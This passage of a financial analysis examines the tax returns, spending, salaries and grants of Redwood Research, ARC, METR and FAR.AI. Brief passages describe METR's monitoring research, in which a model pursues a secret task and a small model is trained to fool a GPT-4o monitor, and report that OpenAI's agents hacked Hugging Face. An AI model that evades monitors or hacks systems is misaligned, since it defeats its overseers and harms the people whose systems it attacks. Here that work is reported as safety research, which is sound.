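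The number of employees is misleading too. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, received $314,922 in 2024, and Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, received $272,164. Fabien Roger, who left in July, received $141,452. Together, their pay equals 98 per cent of the wage bill, so almost everyone else who worked for Redwood must have been a contractor or on another organisation's payroll. Redwood paid one contractor, Aryan Bhatt, $105,000 for research management. It also reported 15 information forms, which US organisations file for payments to contractors and some other non-employees.

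Redwood stayed in the same building even though its rent fell to almost nothing. Its 2024 address was still the same suite as Constellation's. It spent $121,359 on membership dues, which were probably its fee for using the workspace.

Redwood was therefore smaller in 2024 than in 2022, but it spent more on compute relative to wages. Even if all of its 2022 technology and office expenses had been compute, they would have come to 51 cents per dollar of wages.

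### The dispute over spending and output

In March 2023, when Redwood still ran Constellation, anonymous critics argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Redwood had produced too little for its money. They counted just over $21 million in funding, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Redwood had received the first $10 million when it had little to show beyond its founders' reputations. The critics also objected to Redwood's work culture and to its close ties with Open Philanthropy, one of whose chief executives sat on Redwood's board.

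The count of $21 million was a little low. Redwood's returns show $25.9 million in contributions for 2021 and 2022.

The critics pointed out that major machine-learning conferences had accepted only two Redwood papers. They admired one, on how a language model does a simple grammatical task, but thought it no more impressive than the best work by independent researchers and PhD students. Much of Redwood's other research had never been made public.

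The critics compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, which they said received about $3 million a year. In their view, Redwood had 3.5 times CHAI's funding but not 3.5 times its output. They appear to have counted all of the $21 million, spread over two years, as research money, although they estimated that a third of it was for Constellation. Without that third, the ratio is about 2.3. They acknowledged that Redwood compared better by headcount, since only about half of CHAI's researchers worked on existential risk from AI.

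Salaries explain some of the remaining difference. The critics said a junior or mid-level research engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $200,000 to $500,000 at a company and $40,000 to $50,000 for an academic researcher nearby. They later clarified that the academic figure was for PhD students, so the gap would be narrower for experienced staff.

When pressed in the comments, the critics estimated that Redwood could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years. They thought 25 to 30 per cent of its spending had gone on expanding projects before it had a research agenda it was confident in. They gave the example of a programme that briefly brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on interpretability. If two thirds of Redwood's expenses in 2021 and 2022 were for research and training, it spent about $10 million on them, and the critics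 thought it could have saved 20 to 60 per cent of that.

Thomas agreed with much of this. He wrote that Redwood's most important mistake was trying to grow too quickly, and that its rate of output was too low. Two board members with ties to Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, had warned him several times about the pace of growth. He had worried that waiting for a clearer plan would slow learning and deny people the chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong.

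Thomas disagreed about the research itself. He considered Redwood's best work to be causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a model works, which had not appeared at a conference. He also rejected the suggestion that Redwood had started its adversarial training project without knowing the field. He wrote that Redwood had read the earlier papers and consulted experts, although it made important mistakes later. He expected most of Redwood's value to come from scenarios where it produced more research per dollar than it had so far.

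An academic who had advised Redwood also defended it, arguing that the critics' method would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years, because failures always seem predictable afterwards. Another researcher doubted that the money would have gone to better alignment groups without Redwood, since Open Philanthropy was short of time to assess grants, not funds. The academic replied that Redwood had used up that time too.

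A commenter from ARC's evaluations team, which later became METR, said Redwood had helped the team in ways that a count of papers doesn't measure. Redwood's training and outreach had been the team's largest single source of recruits, accounting for three employees and two people on trial at the time, and the team had used Constellation's office while getting started.

Both sides agreed that Redwood had hired too fast, and the falling wage bill in the returns is consistent with that. They disagreed about the value of the research, which can't be judged from the returns. The critics' estimate of $4 million to $8 million over two years works out to $2 million to $4 million a year. Redwood spent $2.2 million in 2024, excluding the transfer to Constellation, which is near the bottom of that range.

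### Reserves for 2025 and 2026

Redwood's deficit in 2024 was $2,900,438, but its net assets fell by only $1,801,373. The return lists the difference of $1,099,065 as a "book/tax" adjustment, an entry that changes net assets but isn't counted in that year's revenue or expenses. Redwood gave no breakdown of the adjustment and did not have its accounts audited that year, so there is no auditor's reconciliation like MIRI's to explain it. In 2022 and 2023, the change in net assets matched the deficit exactly.

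The adjustment may be connected with Constellation, because Redwood cleared several large balances from its books in the same year. Either way, it was not a new donation that Redwood could spend on research.

At the end of 2024, Redwood had $6.1 million in cash and savings, and donors had not restricted any of its net assets. At that year's rate of spending, excluding the transfer, the cash would last until about September 2027 without new grants. At half its 2022 budget, Redwood would use up the cash in less than a year.

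Redwood was still doing research in August 2026. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists a joint report from that month, for which Redwood's chief scientist and two METR employees investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

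## Alignment Research Center and METR: one budget that became two

Redwood's transfer to Constellation made its 2023 spending look larger than it was. A $4.6 million transfer did the same to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) 2024 spending, when its evaluations team became METR. ARC and METR both filed returns for that year, so anyone can remove the overlap exactly.

ARC began as a small theory group run by Paul Christiano. In 2022 it hired Elizabeth Barnes and started ARC Evals, a project to test advanced AI models independently of the companies that build them, according to METR posts excerpted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and by December it had renamed itself METR.

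### ARC's expenses from 2021 to 2024

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $475,650 | $153,352 | $322,298 |
| 2022 | $4,466,022 | $1,425,170 | $3,363,150 |
| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | $7,134,612 |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | $3,299,798 |

The revenue and expenses for 2021, 2023 and 2024 are from Grantable. Intellispect rounds 2022 expenses to $1.4 million. Subtracting the $3,040,852 rise in ARC's net assets that year from its revenue of $4,466,022 gives the exact amount, $1,425,170.

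ARC was founded in 2021, so growth rates measured from that year mean little. The rise from 2022 to 2023 is more informative. Expenses more than quadrupled, and the number of employees rose from 8 to 28. In 2023, ARC spent $3.5 million on pay and benefits and $2.8 million on everything else.

Both of ARC's programmes were active that year, according to Cause IQ. The theory team hired two people, hosted five visiting researchers and offered an international prize for a problem in matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers). The evaluations team developed a method for testing AI agents on realistic tasks and tried it on unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, contributed $1,846,000 specifically for the evaluations team.

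ARC's expenses rose by another 44 per cent in 2024, but only because of the grant to METR. Excluding the grant, they fell by 28 per cent, to $4.5 million, because ARC stopped paying for evaluations partway through the year.

### The grant that appears in both budgets

Schedule I of ARC's 2024 return, as Siviq reproduces it, lists one recipient, Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc, and gives the purpose as "program spin-off". ARC gave it $4,477,169 in cash and $76,766 in other assets, a total of $4,553,935.

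The other assets were almost certainly equipment. The book value of ARC's equipment fell by $96,510 during the year, from $96,644 to $134. Depreciation accounted for $19,744 of that, and the remaining $76,766 equals the non-cash part of the grant.

METR's first return, also for 2024, shows revenue of $13,639,155 and expenses of $8,234,524. Adding its expenses to ARC's gives a figure that is much too high:

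| 2024 | Expenses |
|---|---|
| ARC | $9,054,183 |
| METR | $8,234,524 |
| Simple total | $17,288,707 |
| Less ARC's grant to METR | −$4,553,935 |
| Spending by the two organisations | $12,734,772 |

Combined spending was about $12.7 million, excluding the grant to METR. The simple total is 36 per cent too high. Subtracting the grant is right even if METR saved some of the money, because the grant funds work only when METR spends it.

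The error inflates the growth rate. ARC spent $6.3 million in 2023, when it housed both teams. From that base, spending on the two programmes rose by 103 per cent in 2024 using the corrected total, compared with 176 per cent using the simple total. The corrected total is still about nine times the 2022 level.

The same correction applies to revenue. The two returns show a combined $18.9 million, but only $14.3 million came from outside the two organizations. ARC's grant was a third of METR's revenue. Without it, METR's surplus would have been about $850,000 instead of $5.4 million.

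ARC funded the grant from money it had already raised. It began 2024 with net assets of $7.1 million, the result of large surpluses in 2022 and 2023, and the grant equalled 64 per cent of that. Donor restrictions applied to $1,146,000 of ARC's net assets at the start of the year and to none at the end. Some of the restricted money may have been left over from the Founders Pledge gift, which ARC would have had to spend on evaluations or pass on.

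The corrected total may still include a smaller amount of double-counted spending. At the end of 2024 METR owed ARC $490,179, perhaps because ARC had paid some of METR's bills. If both organisations recorded those costs as expenses, the total is up to 4 per cent too high.

Anyone who combines grant databases with the tax returns could also easily count the same money in two different years, because the databases don't always assign the transfer to the same year. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center*, a profile for grant seekers, dates the transfer to 2025. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* likewise lists METR's 2024 revenue and expenses under 2025.

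### How the staff moved

ARC's return dates the completion of the split to May 2024, and the pay tables fit that date closely. Six of the people on METR's list also received pay from a related organisation that year. The amounts below are from ProPublica:

| Person | Paid by METR | Paid by related organisation | Related share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Abele | $190,395 | $52,375 | 22% |
| Tao Lin | $184,335 | $84,127 | 31% |
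| Elizabeth Barnes | $172,737 | $75,637 | 30% |
| Chris Painter | $167,556 | $84,123 | 33% |
| Hjalmar Wijk | $160,170 | $67,212 | 30% |
| Kyle Scott | $141,577 | $94,127 | 40% |

Kyle Scott's entries show that the related organisation was ARC. Scott was an officer of both organisations, and ARC's return swaps the two amounts, listing $94,127 from ARC and $141,577 from a related organisation.

Barnes, Lin, Painter and Wijk each received 30 to 33 per cent of their pay from ARC. If their salaries were constant through the year, that equals three and a half to four months' pay, so they probably moved to METR in the second half of April. If they got a raise at METR, they would have moved a little later. ARC had also paid Barnes $224,576 and Wijk $194,290 in 2023, according to Lucido Data.

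METR's list also includes five people who received pay from METR but none from ARC. Four of them received between $215,587 and $243,560, close to what most of the others earned from the two organisations combined. METR may therefore have been paying some staff since early in the year, while the rest were still on ARC's payroll.

Because of the staggered move, neither organisation's employee count reliably reflects its size. ARC reported 38 employees for 2024, ten more than the year before, but that count includes the evaluations staff who left in the spring, and ARC ended the year much smaller.

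METR's 2024 expenses are also a low base for measuring its later growth. ARC spent $2,085,647 on evaluations before the split was complete, not counting the grant. Together with METR's own expenses, that brings the cost of the evaluation work in 2024 to at least $10.3 million, about a fifth of which is missing from METR's return. If METR spent $10.3 million in 2025, its returns would show growth of 25 per cent even though spending on the work had not grown.

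### What theory and agent testing cost

ARC spent $1,880,951 on its theory programme in 2024, less than a fifth of what the evaluation work cost. Management and fundraising came to another $533,650. If all of that was for theory, ARC's continuing work cost $2.4 million, and the $3.2 million it had in cash and savings at the end of the year would have paid for nearly 16 months at that rate.

ARC's theory team looks for alignment methods that would still work on much more capable models. Its first report was about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. ARC has offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on that problem, according to Kindora. In 2024 the team hired three full-time researchers, hosted about eight visitors and published papers on subjects such as defending against backdoors, hidden behaviours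 that a particular input triggers. It also published its first experimental paper on estimating the probability of very rare outputs from language models.

Testing AI agents requires more kinds of spending. METR's staff write computer tasks for an agent, build the software that runs it, and check the results. METR also needs access to the model, and it pays people to do many of the same tasks because it measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes.

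The table below shows the 2024 spending that ARC and METR reported in Part IX. ProPublica's summary of METR's return lists only the two wage lines separately, so the dashes mark amounts included in METR's other costs.

| Type of expense, 2024 | ARC | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and key employees (line 5) | $435,392 | $1,118,235 |
| Other salaries and wages (line 7) | $2,339,576 | $2,962,402 |
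| **Wage bill** | **$2,774,968** | **$4,080,637** |
| Contractors, except legal and accounting | $650,637 | – |
| Rent and occupancy | $395,119 | – |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $285,641 | – |
| Legal and accounting | $130,142 | – |
| Information technology | $110,760 | – |
| Research awards | $62,187 | – |
| Office expenses | $30,202 | – |
| Everything else | $60,592 | – |
| **All costs other than wages** | **$1,725,280** | **$4,153,887** |
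| **Total, excluding ARC's grant to METR** | **$4,500,248** | **$8,234,524** |

Wages were 62 per cent of ARC's expenses, excluding the grant, and 50 per cent of METR's. The difference in wage share between theory and testing is probably larger than this, because ARC's figures include several months of evaluations.

Salaries differed less than budgets did. Mark Xu and Eric Neyman, researchers at ARC, received $197,284 and $239,060. The technical and policy staff who moved to METR received between $227,382 and $268,462 from ARC and METR combined. METR's budget was larger mainly because it employed more people and bought more from outside suppliers.

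ARC's return is the best indication of how METR spent its other $4.2 million, because ARC was paying for the same work until the spring. Contractors were ARC's largest cost after wages. It spent $629,171 on them within its two programmes, compared with $87,860 on information technology.

Many of these contractors did small jobs in other countries. Schedule F of the return lists $356,622 for "technical contractor work" by 82 people abroad, 56 of them in Europe, or about $4,350 each. The theory team had only about eight visitors that year, so most of the 82 probably worked on evaluations. Some may have done test tasks for comparison with AI agents, and others may have written tasks, since METR was asking outsiders for ideas, specifications and working code around the time of the split. METR had used contractors before, as an early version of its home page described the team as a small group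 of employees and contractors.

ARC cannot have spent much on compute in 2024. Even if it recorded some under office expenses, as Redwood did, those expenses were only $30,202. Office expenses, information technology and depreciation together came to $160,706, less than 4 per cent of spending excluding the grant. ARC also reported paying no independent contractor more than $100,000, whereas Redwood had paid more than that to each of three suppliers of compute or model access. METR's technology costs for testing AI models were low partly because AI companies give it free access to them.

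ARC's audited expenses were higher, at $9.5 million, because they include donated services and facilities worth $455,279. Schedule D of the return gives their total value but does not itemize them.

METR may have bought more compute after the split. If its benefits, payroll taxes and rent were in the same proportion to wages as ARC's, they would have cost about $1 million. That would leave $3.2 million for contractors, technology, travel, professional fees and everything else, which is a rough limit on its compute spending. This remainder is 77 cents per dollar of wages, about twice ARC's 38 cents. Given ARC's earlier spending, contractors seem the most likely explanation for the bulk of the gap, but only METR's full expense table could confirm this.

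The two organisations' combined spending rose by $6.5 million from 2023 to 2024. Staff costs account for about 63 per cent of that increase, on the same assumption about benefits and payroll taxes. The common explanation for growing budgets is therefore only partly right here. Experimental work needed many more staff and many paid outsiders, but the filings show no sign of a large compute bill.

### The Audacious Project grant

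METR's largest known award came in October 2024, a few months after it separated from ARC. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, arranged about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR was to study how well AI systems can act as autonomous agents, while RAND concentrated on how people might misuse them. RAND also spends some of its own research funds on related work, according to RAND's *Canary*, so the $38 million is not the full cost of that research.

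METR did not say in its announcement how many years the grant covers. At METR's 2024 rate of spending, $17 million would pay for about two years of work. The grant would average $5.7 million a year over three years, or $3.4 million a year over five.

The tax return shows that METR recorded much of the $17 million Audacious Project grant after 2024. METR's 2024 contributions were $13.6 million, including the $4.6 million from ARC, so $9.0 million came from all other donors. Even if all of that came through the Audacious Project, about $8 million of the grant remained to be recorded.

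METR could report high revenue in 2025 or 2026 from a grant it announced in 2024. An organisation records a multi-year grant as revenue all at once only if the promise is unconditional. The Audacious Project brings together separate donors, such as foundations and wealthy individuals, and some of them may have attached conditions or made their commitments later.

At the end of 2024 METR had net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending.

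### What METR wanted to spend in 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, describes three main areas of work and estimates that each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The total of $15 million is 82 per cent more than METR spent in 2024, and it excludes some smaller plans, such as tracking unintended behaviour by AI models over time. The estimate was part of an appeal to donors, so it shows what METR hoped to do rather than what it could already fund.

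One of the three areas is measuring AI capabilities, where costs rise as AI improves. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It has doubled about every seven months for six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, and by late 2025 the best models could do many of them, so METR was building longer ones. Timing a paid expert on a week-long task costs far more than timing one on an hour-long task. If METR kept timing the same number of tasks at the limit of what agents can do, the hours of work it had to pay for would also double about every seven months.

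METR also pays for people's time in its studies of whether AI tools make programmers faster. The first was a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks. By November 2025, a longer study had about 40 developers, who had completed around 300 tasks. METR had also helped run a competition in which more than 100 programmers built software from scratch, to collect similar data on new projects.

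Research on monitoring, the second area, relies more on models than on human testers. METR's researchers give a model one task to do openly and another to do secretly, then measure how often an automated monitor notices. In one experiment, a model worked on a PhD-level science problem while trying to convince the monitor that the problem was from a different field. In another, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters until it could fool a monitor based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model thought to be about 25 times larger. This work needs training runs and a lot of model access, so it could raise METR's compute costs if the companies did not supply the access free.

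The third area is risk assessment, in which METR judges how likely a company is to lose control of its AI systems. Its evidence includes tests of the company's models and information the company provides. Most of the cost is probably staff time. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. It has since published a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

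METR's staff list has also grown. Its website now lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to leaders and policy staff. Several of them have worked with the other organisations in these filings. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's best-paid employee in 2024, Ajeya Cotra used to be on Redwood's board, and Lucas Sato was on ARC's payroll for at least part of 2024.

### Donors and the rule on company money

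METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI developers. It assesses those companies' models and publishes the results, so their money would create a conflict of interest. Refusing employees' gifts is costly because many of the people who know METR's work best and can afford large donations work at those companies. The rule does not cover model access, and METR says it uses significant amounts of free access.

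METR's donors now include foundations such as the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. It has also received money from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR reported no income from services in 2024, so the contract income should first appear in a later return.

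Grant records identify only a small part of METR's early funding. Impala lists three grants to METR in 2024, from ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The median was about $184,000, so the two smaller grants totaled at most about $370,000. That leaves around $8.7 million of METR's contributions that year without a named source in Impala's list. Smaller gifts will stay hard to trace because METR asks most donors to give through the donation platform Every.org, which combines their gifts and passes them on in batches.

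## FAR.AI: technology spending close to the wage bill

FAR.AI spent $1.93 million on information technology in 2024, almost as much as the $2.01 million it spent on wages. ARC's technology spending that year was about 4 per cent of its wage bill, and MIRI's was at most 2.5 per cent. Of the organisations covered so far, FAR.AI therefore seems to fit best with the common explanation that budgets are growing because experiments need expensive compute.

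FAR.AI's stated aim of doing research that universities can't afford fits that explanation too. According to its Charity Navigator profile, this research is also not yet ready for companies to commercialise. Much of FAR.AI's research is on robustness, or how well AI systems hold up when someone tries to make them fail. FAR.AI also says on its website that it turns promising ideas into prototypes "at near-frontier scale", meaning close to the size of the most capable models.

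### From a sponsored project to its own returns

FAR.AI's first return shows almost no activity because the organization left its fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, only in October 2022. IRS data on 501c3Lookup, a directory of US charities, show revenue of $1,507,686 for 2022 and assets of $1,493,634 at the end of the year. If FAR.AI had no significant debts by then, it had spent only about $14,000. Later figures support this estimate, since subtracting the 2023 surplus from net assets at the end of 2023 gives $1,493,682 for the end of 2022, within $48 of the assets in the IRS data.

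The 2023 and 2024 figures below are from FAR.AI's 2024 return on Siviq.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Pay and benefits | Grants to others | All other costs | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from October | $1,507,686 | about $14,000 | – | – | – | about $1.49m |
| 2023 | $8,076,314 | $2,800,898 | $932,868 | $45,000 | $1,823,030 | $6,769,098 |
| 2024 | $24,293,765 | $8,602,996 | $2,264,469 | $1,460,000 | $4,878,527 | $22,459,867 |

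FAR.AI's expenses and revenue both tripled between 2023 and 2024. This is the only useful comparison, because growth measured from 2022 would be too high to be useful. By December 2023, FAR.AI was already running a shared workspace and building up the field as well as doing research, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It had 12 full-time staff then, and its 2024 return lists 22 employees over the year.

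By 2024 FAR.AI had also become a fiscal sponsor. Its third-highest-paid employee, Conor McGurk, was paid $156,487 as fiscally sponsored project director. FAR.AI's totals include the project's costs, but the return does not list them separately, so part of the growth may belong to a group that will later file its own return.

### What FAR.AI bought in 2024

| Type of expense | 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
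| Wage bill | $2,005,983 | 23.3% |
| Information technology | $1,925,821 | 22.4% |
| Grants to others | $1,460,000 | 17.0% |
| Contractors, except legal and accounting | $972,870 | 11.3% |
| Travel | $576,049 | 6.7% |
| Rent and occupancy | $517,275 | 6.0% |
| Meals and catering | $433,422 | 5.0% |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $258,486 | 3.0% |
| Office expenses | $213,431 | 2.5% |
| Legal and accounting | $168,557 | 2.0% |
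| Everything else | $71,102 | 0.8% |
| Total | $8,602,996 | 100% |

Excluding the grants, which paid for research elsewhere, FAR.AI spent $7.14 million and technology was 27 per cent of it.

As with MIRI, the wage bill is slightly too high because the line for officers includes benefits. The $428,808 on that line equals the pay and benefits of Adam Gleave, the chief executive, and Karl Berzins, then chief operating officer. Their benefits came to $16,836. Gleave's pay rose by 60 per cent that year, from the $143,628 that Lucido Data lists for 2023 to $229,331, but the increase accounts for less than 2 per cent of the growth in spending.

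FAR.AI also paid contractors almost $1 million, so comparing technology spending with wages alone overstates its size relative to the cost of people. Wages, benefits, payroll taxes and contractor fees together came to $3.2 million, and technology spending was equal to about 59% of that. FAR.AI had to itemise the contractor fees, but its schedule only repeats the main table's split between programmes ($713,150) and administration ($259,720), so it is unclear what the contractors did.

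### Reading the information technology line

Besides compute and ordinary office technology, FAR.AI's technology line could include workspace equipment, such as video conferencing systems, or technical services for events. Several details in the return help narrow this down.

FAR.AI assigned $1,924,102 of its technology line to programmes and $1,719 to management. Office technology would normally be spread across all staff, and management made up 23 per cent of the wage bill. If FAR.AI split its general technology costs in the same proportion, they came to less than $8,000. It may have put laptops and subscriptions under office expenses instead, since it assigned $87,733 of those to management. Either way, nearly all of the technology line went on something bought specifically for programmes.

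FAR.AI had set up a computing cluster called flamingo for its staff and partner organisations by late 2023, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. But all the equipment it owned at the end of 2024 had cost $134,544, far too little for a large cluster of AI chips, and depreciation for the year was $17,072. So FAR.AI must have rented most of the computing power it used, or received it from someone else. Rented capacity normally appears as an expense in the year of use, so the 2024 technology spending figure should be close to what FAR.AI consumed that year.

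Redwood's return lists three suppliers of compute and model access. FAR.AI's return, as Siviq reproduces it, lists no contractor that received more than $100,000. FAR.AI probably did not count cloud companies as independent contractors, since otherwise it would have had to spread its $1.9 million of technology spending over at least 20 suppliers. Named suppliers, the strongest kind of evidence for Redwood's compute bill, are therefore not available for FAR.AI.

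FAR.AI spent $2,956,925 on its research programme, which limits how much of the technology line could have been for research. If all of it was, only about $1.03 million remained for researchers' pay, contractors, travel and everything else. The two technical staff named in the return, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Ian McKenzie, each cost about $143,000 including benefits. At that rate, $1.03 million would pay for seven researchers, which is possible but low for a group that published 12 papers that year. With ten researchers, at most $1.5 million of the technology line could have been for research, and at least $400,000 would have gone to the workspace or events.

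Some of the compute was probably for people outside FAR.AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $645,750 for the research expenses of independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher. Another charity gave it $400,100 in 2023 for "Ethan Perez Compute and other expenses for LLM alignment research", according to Grantable. Open Philanthropy made another grant for such projects in July 2024, first recorded as $2.4 million and later reduced to $680,000, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)*.

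These grants affect the comparison with wages because FAR.AI's wage bill may not include the researchers' pay. If FAR.AI spent the whole $645,750 on compute in 2024, its technology spending on other work was $1.28 million, or 64 cents per dollar of wages instead of 96. If it also spent the whole $680,000 on compute that year, the figure would be only 30 cents. The second case is extreme, since FAR.AI received the July grant halfway through the year and research expenses can include more than compute.

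Most of the technology spending was probably for compute or paid model access, but some may have been for events or the workspace, and a good part may have been for outside researchers. The total therefore doesn't establish that a FAR.AI researcher needed a dollar of compute for every dollar of salary.

### Whether the technology share rose

FAR.AI's 2024 return lists 2023 expenses in only three broad groups, with no separate figure for technology. The $1,823,030 of "other expenses" in 2023 covered technology, rent, contractors, travel and catering. Technology alone cost more than that in 2024, so technology spending must have grown in dollars.

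Technology's share of the budget may hardly have changed. Excluding grants, pay and benefits were 34 per cent of spending in 2023 and 32 per cent in 2024, so FAR.AI was already spending about two thirds of its money on things other than employees before its budget tripled. If technology made up 39 per cent of other expenses in both years, it cost about $720,000 in 2023, or 26 per cent of spending excluding grants, compared with 27 per cent in 2024. The actual 2023 figure could be much higher or lower, and is in that year's return, which FAR.AI links to from its disclosures page. The 2022 figure would be of little use, because total expenses on FAR.AI's own return were so small that year.

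If the share was in fact stable, compute spending grew at about the same rate as the rest of the budget. Pay and benefits account for 23 per cent of the $5.8 million increase in spending, new grants to others for 24 per cent, and all other costs, including technology, for 53 per cent. If technology spending in 2023 was $720,000, as estimated, it accounts for about 21 per cent of the increase by itself.

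### How much of the tripling was research

Research was FAR.AI's largest programme in 2024 but only about a third of its spending:

| Purpose | 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $2,956,925 | 34% |
| Events and workshops | $1,957,949 | 23% |
| Grants to other researchers | $1,460,000 | 17% |
| Berkeley workspace | $1,142,509 | 13% |
| Management | $1,085,613 | 13% |
| Total | $8,602,996 | 100% |

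Part of the management cost supported research. Dividing the whole cost among research, events and the workspace in proportion to their spending would bring research to about $3.5 million, or 41 per cent of the total.

There is no such split for 2023, but the 2024 figures imply that most of the tripling came from FAR.AI's work other than research. Even if FAR.AI had spent nothing on research in 2023, the $2.96 million it spent in 2024 would explain only 51 per cent of the growth, and it obviously spent something. If research made up the same share of spending excluding grants in both years, it cost about $1.14 million in 2023 and accounts for 31 per cent of the increase. If it made up two thirds of the smaller 2023 budget, which is plausible for an organisation that had not yet expanded its events, it accounts for only 19 per cent.

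FAR.AI's grants to others rose from $45,000 to $1.46 million, and it told the IRS that it had started a significant new programme that year. Its total spending grew by a factor of 3.1, or 2.6 excluding grants.

All $1.46 million went to one recipient in Europe for "research studies". FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page lists four grantees, all at universities, and the only one in Europe is Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, so the money was almost certainly for his project. The project covers several ways advanced models can fail, including data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The other three grantees are in the United States. FAR.AI reported no domestic grants for 2024, so it probably paid them later.

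This one grant equalled half of what FAR.AI spent on its own research programme. FAR.AI paid a university to do the work, which complicates the idea that it exists to do what universities can't afford. ETH Zurich may have spent some of the money on compute, but that spending wouldn't appear in FAR.AI's technology line.

Events were the second-largest programme. FAR.AI held large alignment workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe, and smaller meetings for researchers, companies and policymakers. These probably account for most of the $576,049 spent on travel and much of the $433,422 spent on meals. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded $1.8 million over two years for this kind of work, according to *FAR AI — AI Field Building* from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

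The workspace, FAR.Labs, opened in Berkeley in March 2023 and had 40 to 50 members in 2024. It cost roughly $23,000 to $29,000 per member that year, including seminars and a residence programme for new organisations. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* described it as running at cost or a slight loss, with the aim that members' fees would eventually cover everything. They still did not in 2024, when FAR.AI's earned income from all sources was $429,091. Fees therefore covered at most 38 per cent of the workspace's cost, and donors paid at least $713,000. FAR.Labs was still much cheaper than Constellation, which made Redwood's budget hard to interpret.

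### The $14.8 million of restricted funds

FAR.AI's revenue in 2024 was almost three times its expenses, leaving a surplus of $15.7 million. Restricted funds, which it could not spend freely, rose from $1.4 million to $14.8 million during the year. That increase accounts for 85 per cent of the surplus.

The main source was probably a $12 million grant that Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI in June 2024 to pass on to other researchers (Longterm Wiki, *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*). If the $1.46 million for Europe came out of this grant, $10.5 million was left at the end of the year. FAR.AI was also partway through two other grants, the $1.8 million for events and $2.16 million over three years for general support, the second of which Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* dates to April 2024. If FAR.AI spent both grants evenly over time, about $2.7 million remained. These balances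 total $13.3 million, or 90 per cent of the restricted funds. The match is only approximate, because Good Ventures changed the amount of the general support grant in 2025 and FAR.AI does not say which grants make up the restricted funds.

FAR.AI had already received most of the money. At the end of 2024, it held $19.4 million in cash and savings and was owed another $3.1 million.

FAR.AI's expenses could therefore rise a lot in later years without any growth in its own research. If it passes on the remaining $10.5 million over three years, its expenses will rise by $3.5 million a year, more than its research programme cost in 2024. The whole amount could also fall in one year if FAR.AI commits to multi-year grants and records them in full at the start. Future returns will need the same correction as ARC's and Redwood's.

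FAR.AI also cannot use the regranting money to pay its own staff. Its unrestricted net assets were $7.7 million, enough for about 13 months at the 2024 rate of spending, excluding grants. Dividing total net assets of $22.5 million by total expenses gives 31 months, which is misleading because the total includes restricted funds.

### The cap on money from AI companies

FAR.AI does paid work for the companies whose models it studies, including testing models before release. METR refuses money from AI companies, but FAR.AI accepts up to 10 per cent of its total annual revenue from them and from charities acting on their behalf, under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*. FAR.AI charges companies market rates where practical, so that donors do not subsidise them, and may work for governments and nonprofits for free.

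Under the policy, FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish what it learns as long as it does not disclose confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. It may sign confidentiality agreements, and it often cannot discuss its tests of unreleased models, but it will not accept terms that limit what it can publish about publicly available models.

FAR.AI's paid work for AI companies was well below the limit in 2024. All of its earned income, including any from members of the workspace, came to 1.8 per cent of revenue that year and 4.2 per cent in 2023. Any gifts from companies would be in the contributions line, without the donors' names. FAR.AI has promised to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for commercial developers, but its disclosures page has no figure.

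The cap is flawed because it depends on revenue, which can far exceed what an organisation spends. Ten per cent of FAR.AI's 2024 revenue was $2.4 million, more than its wage bill and equal to 28 per cent of its expenses. Much of that revenue was for grants to other researchers, so it did not make FAR.AI's own staff less dependent on clients. A limit of 10 per cent of expenses, excluding grants, would have been about $714,000. In a year when FAR.AI received few new grants, the existing rule could be much stricter than a limit based on expenses.

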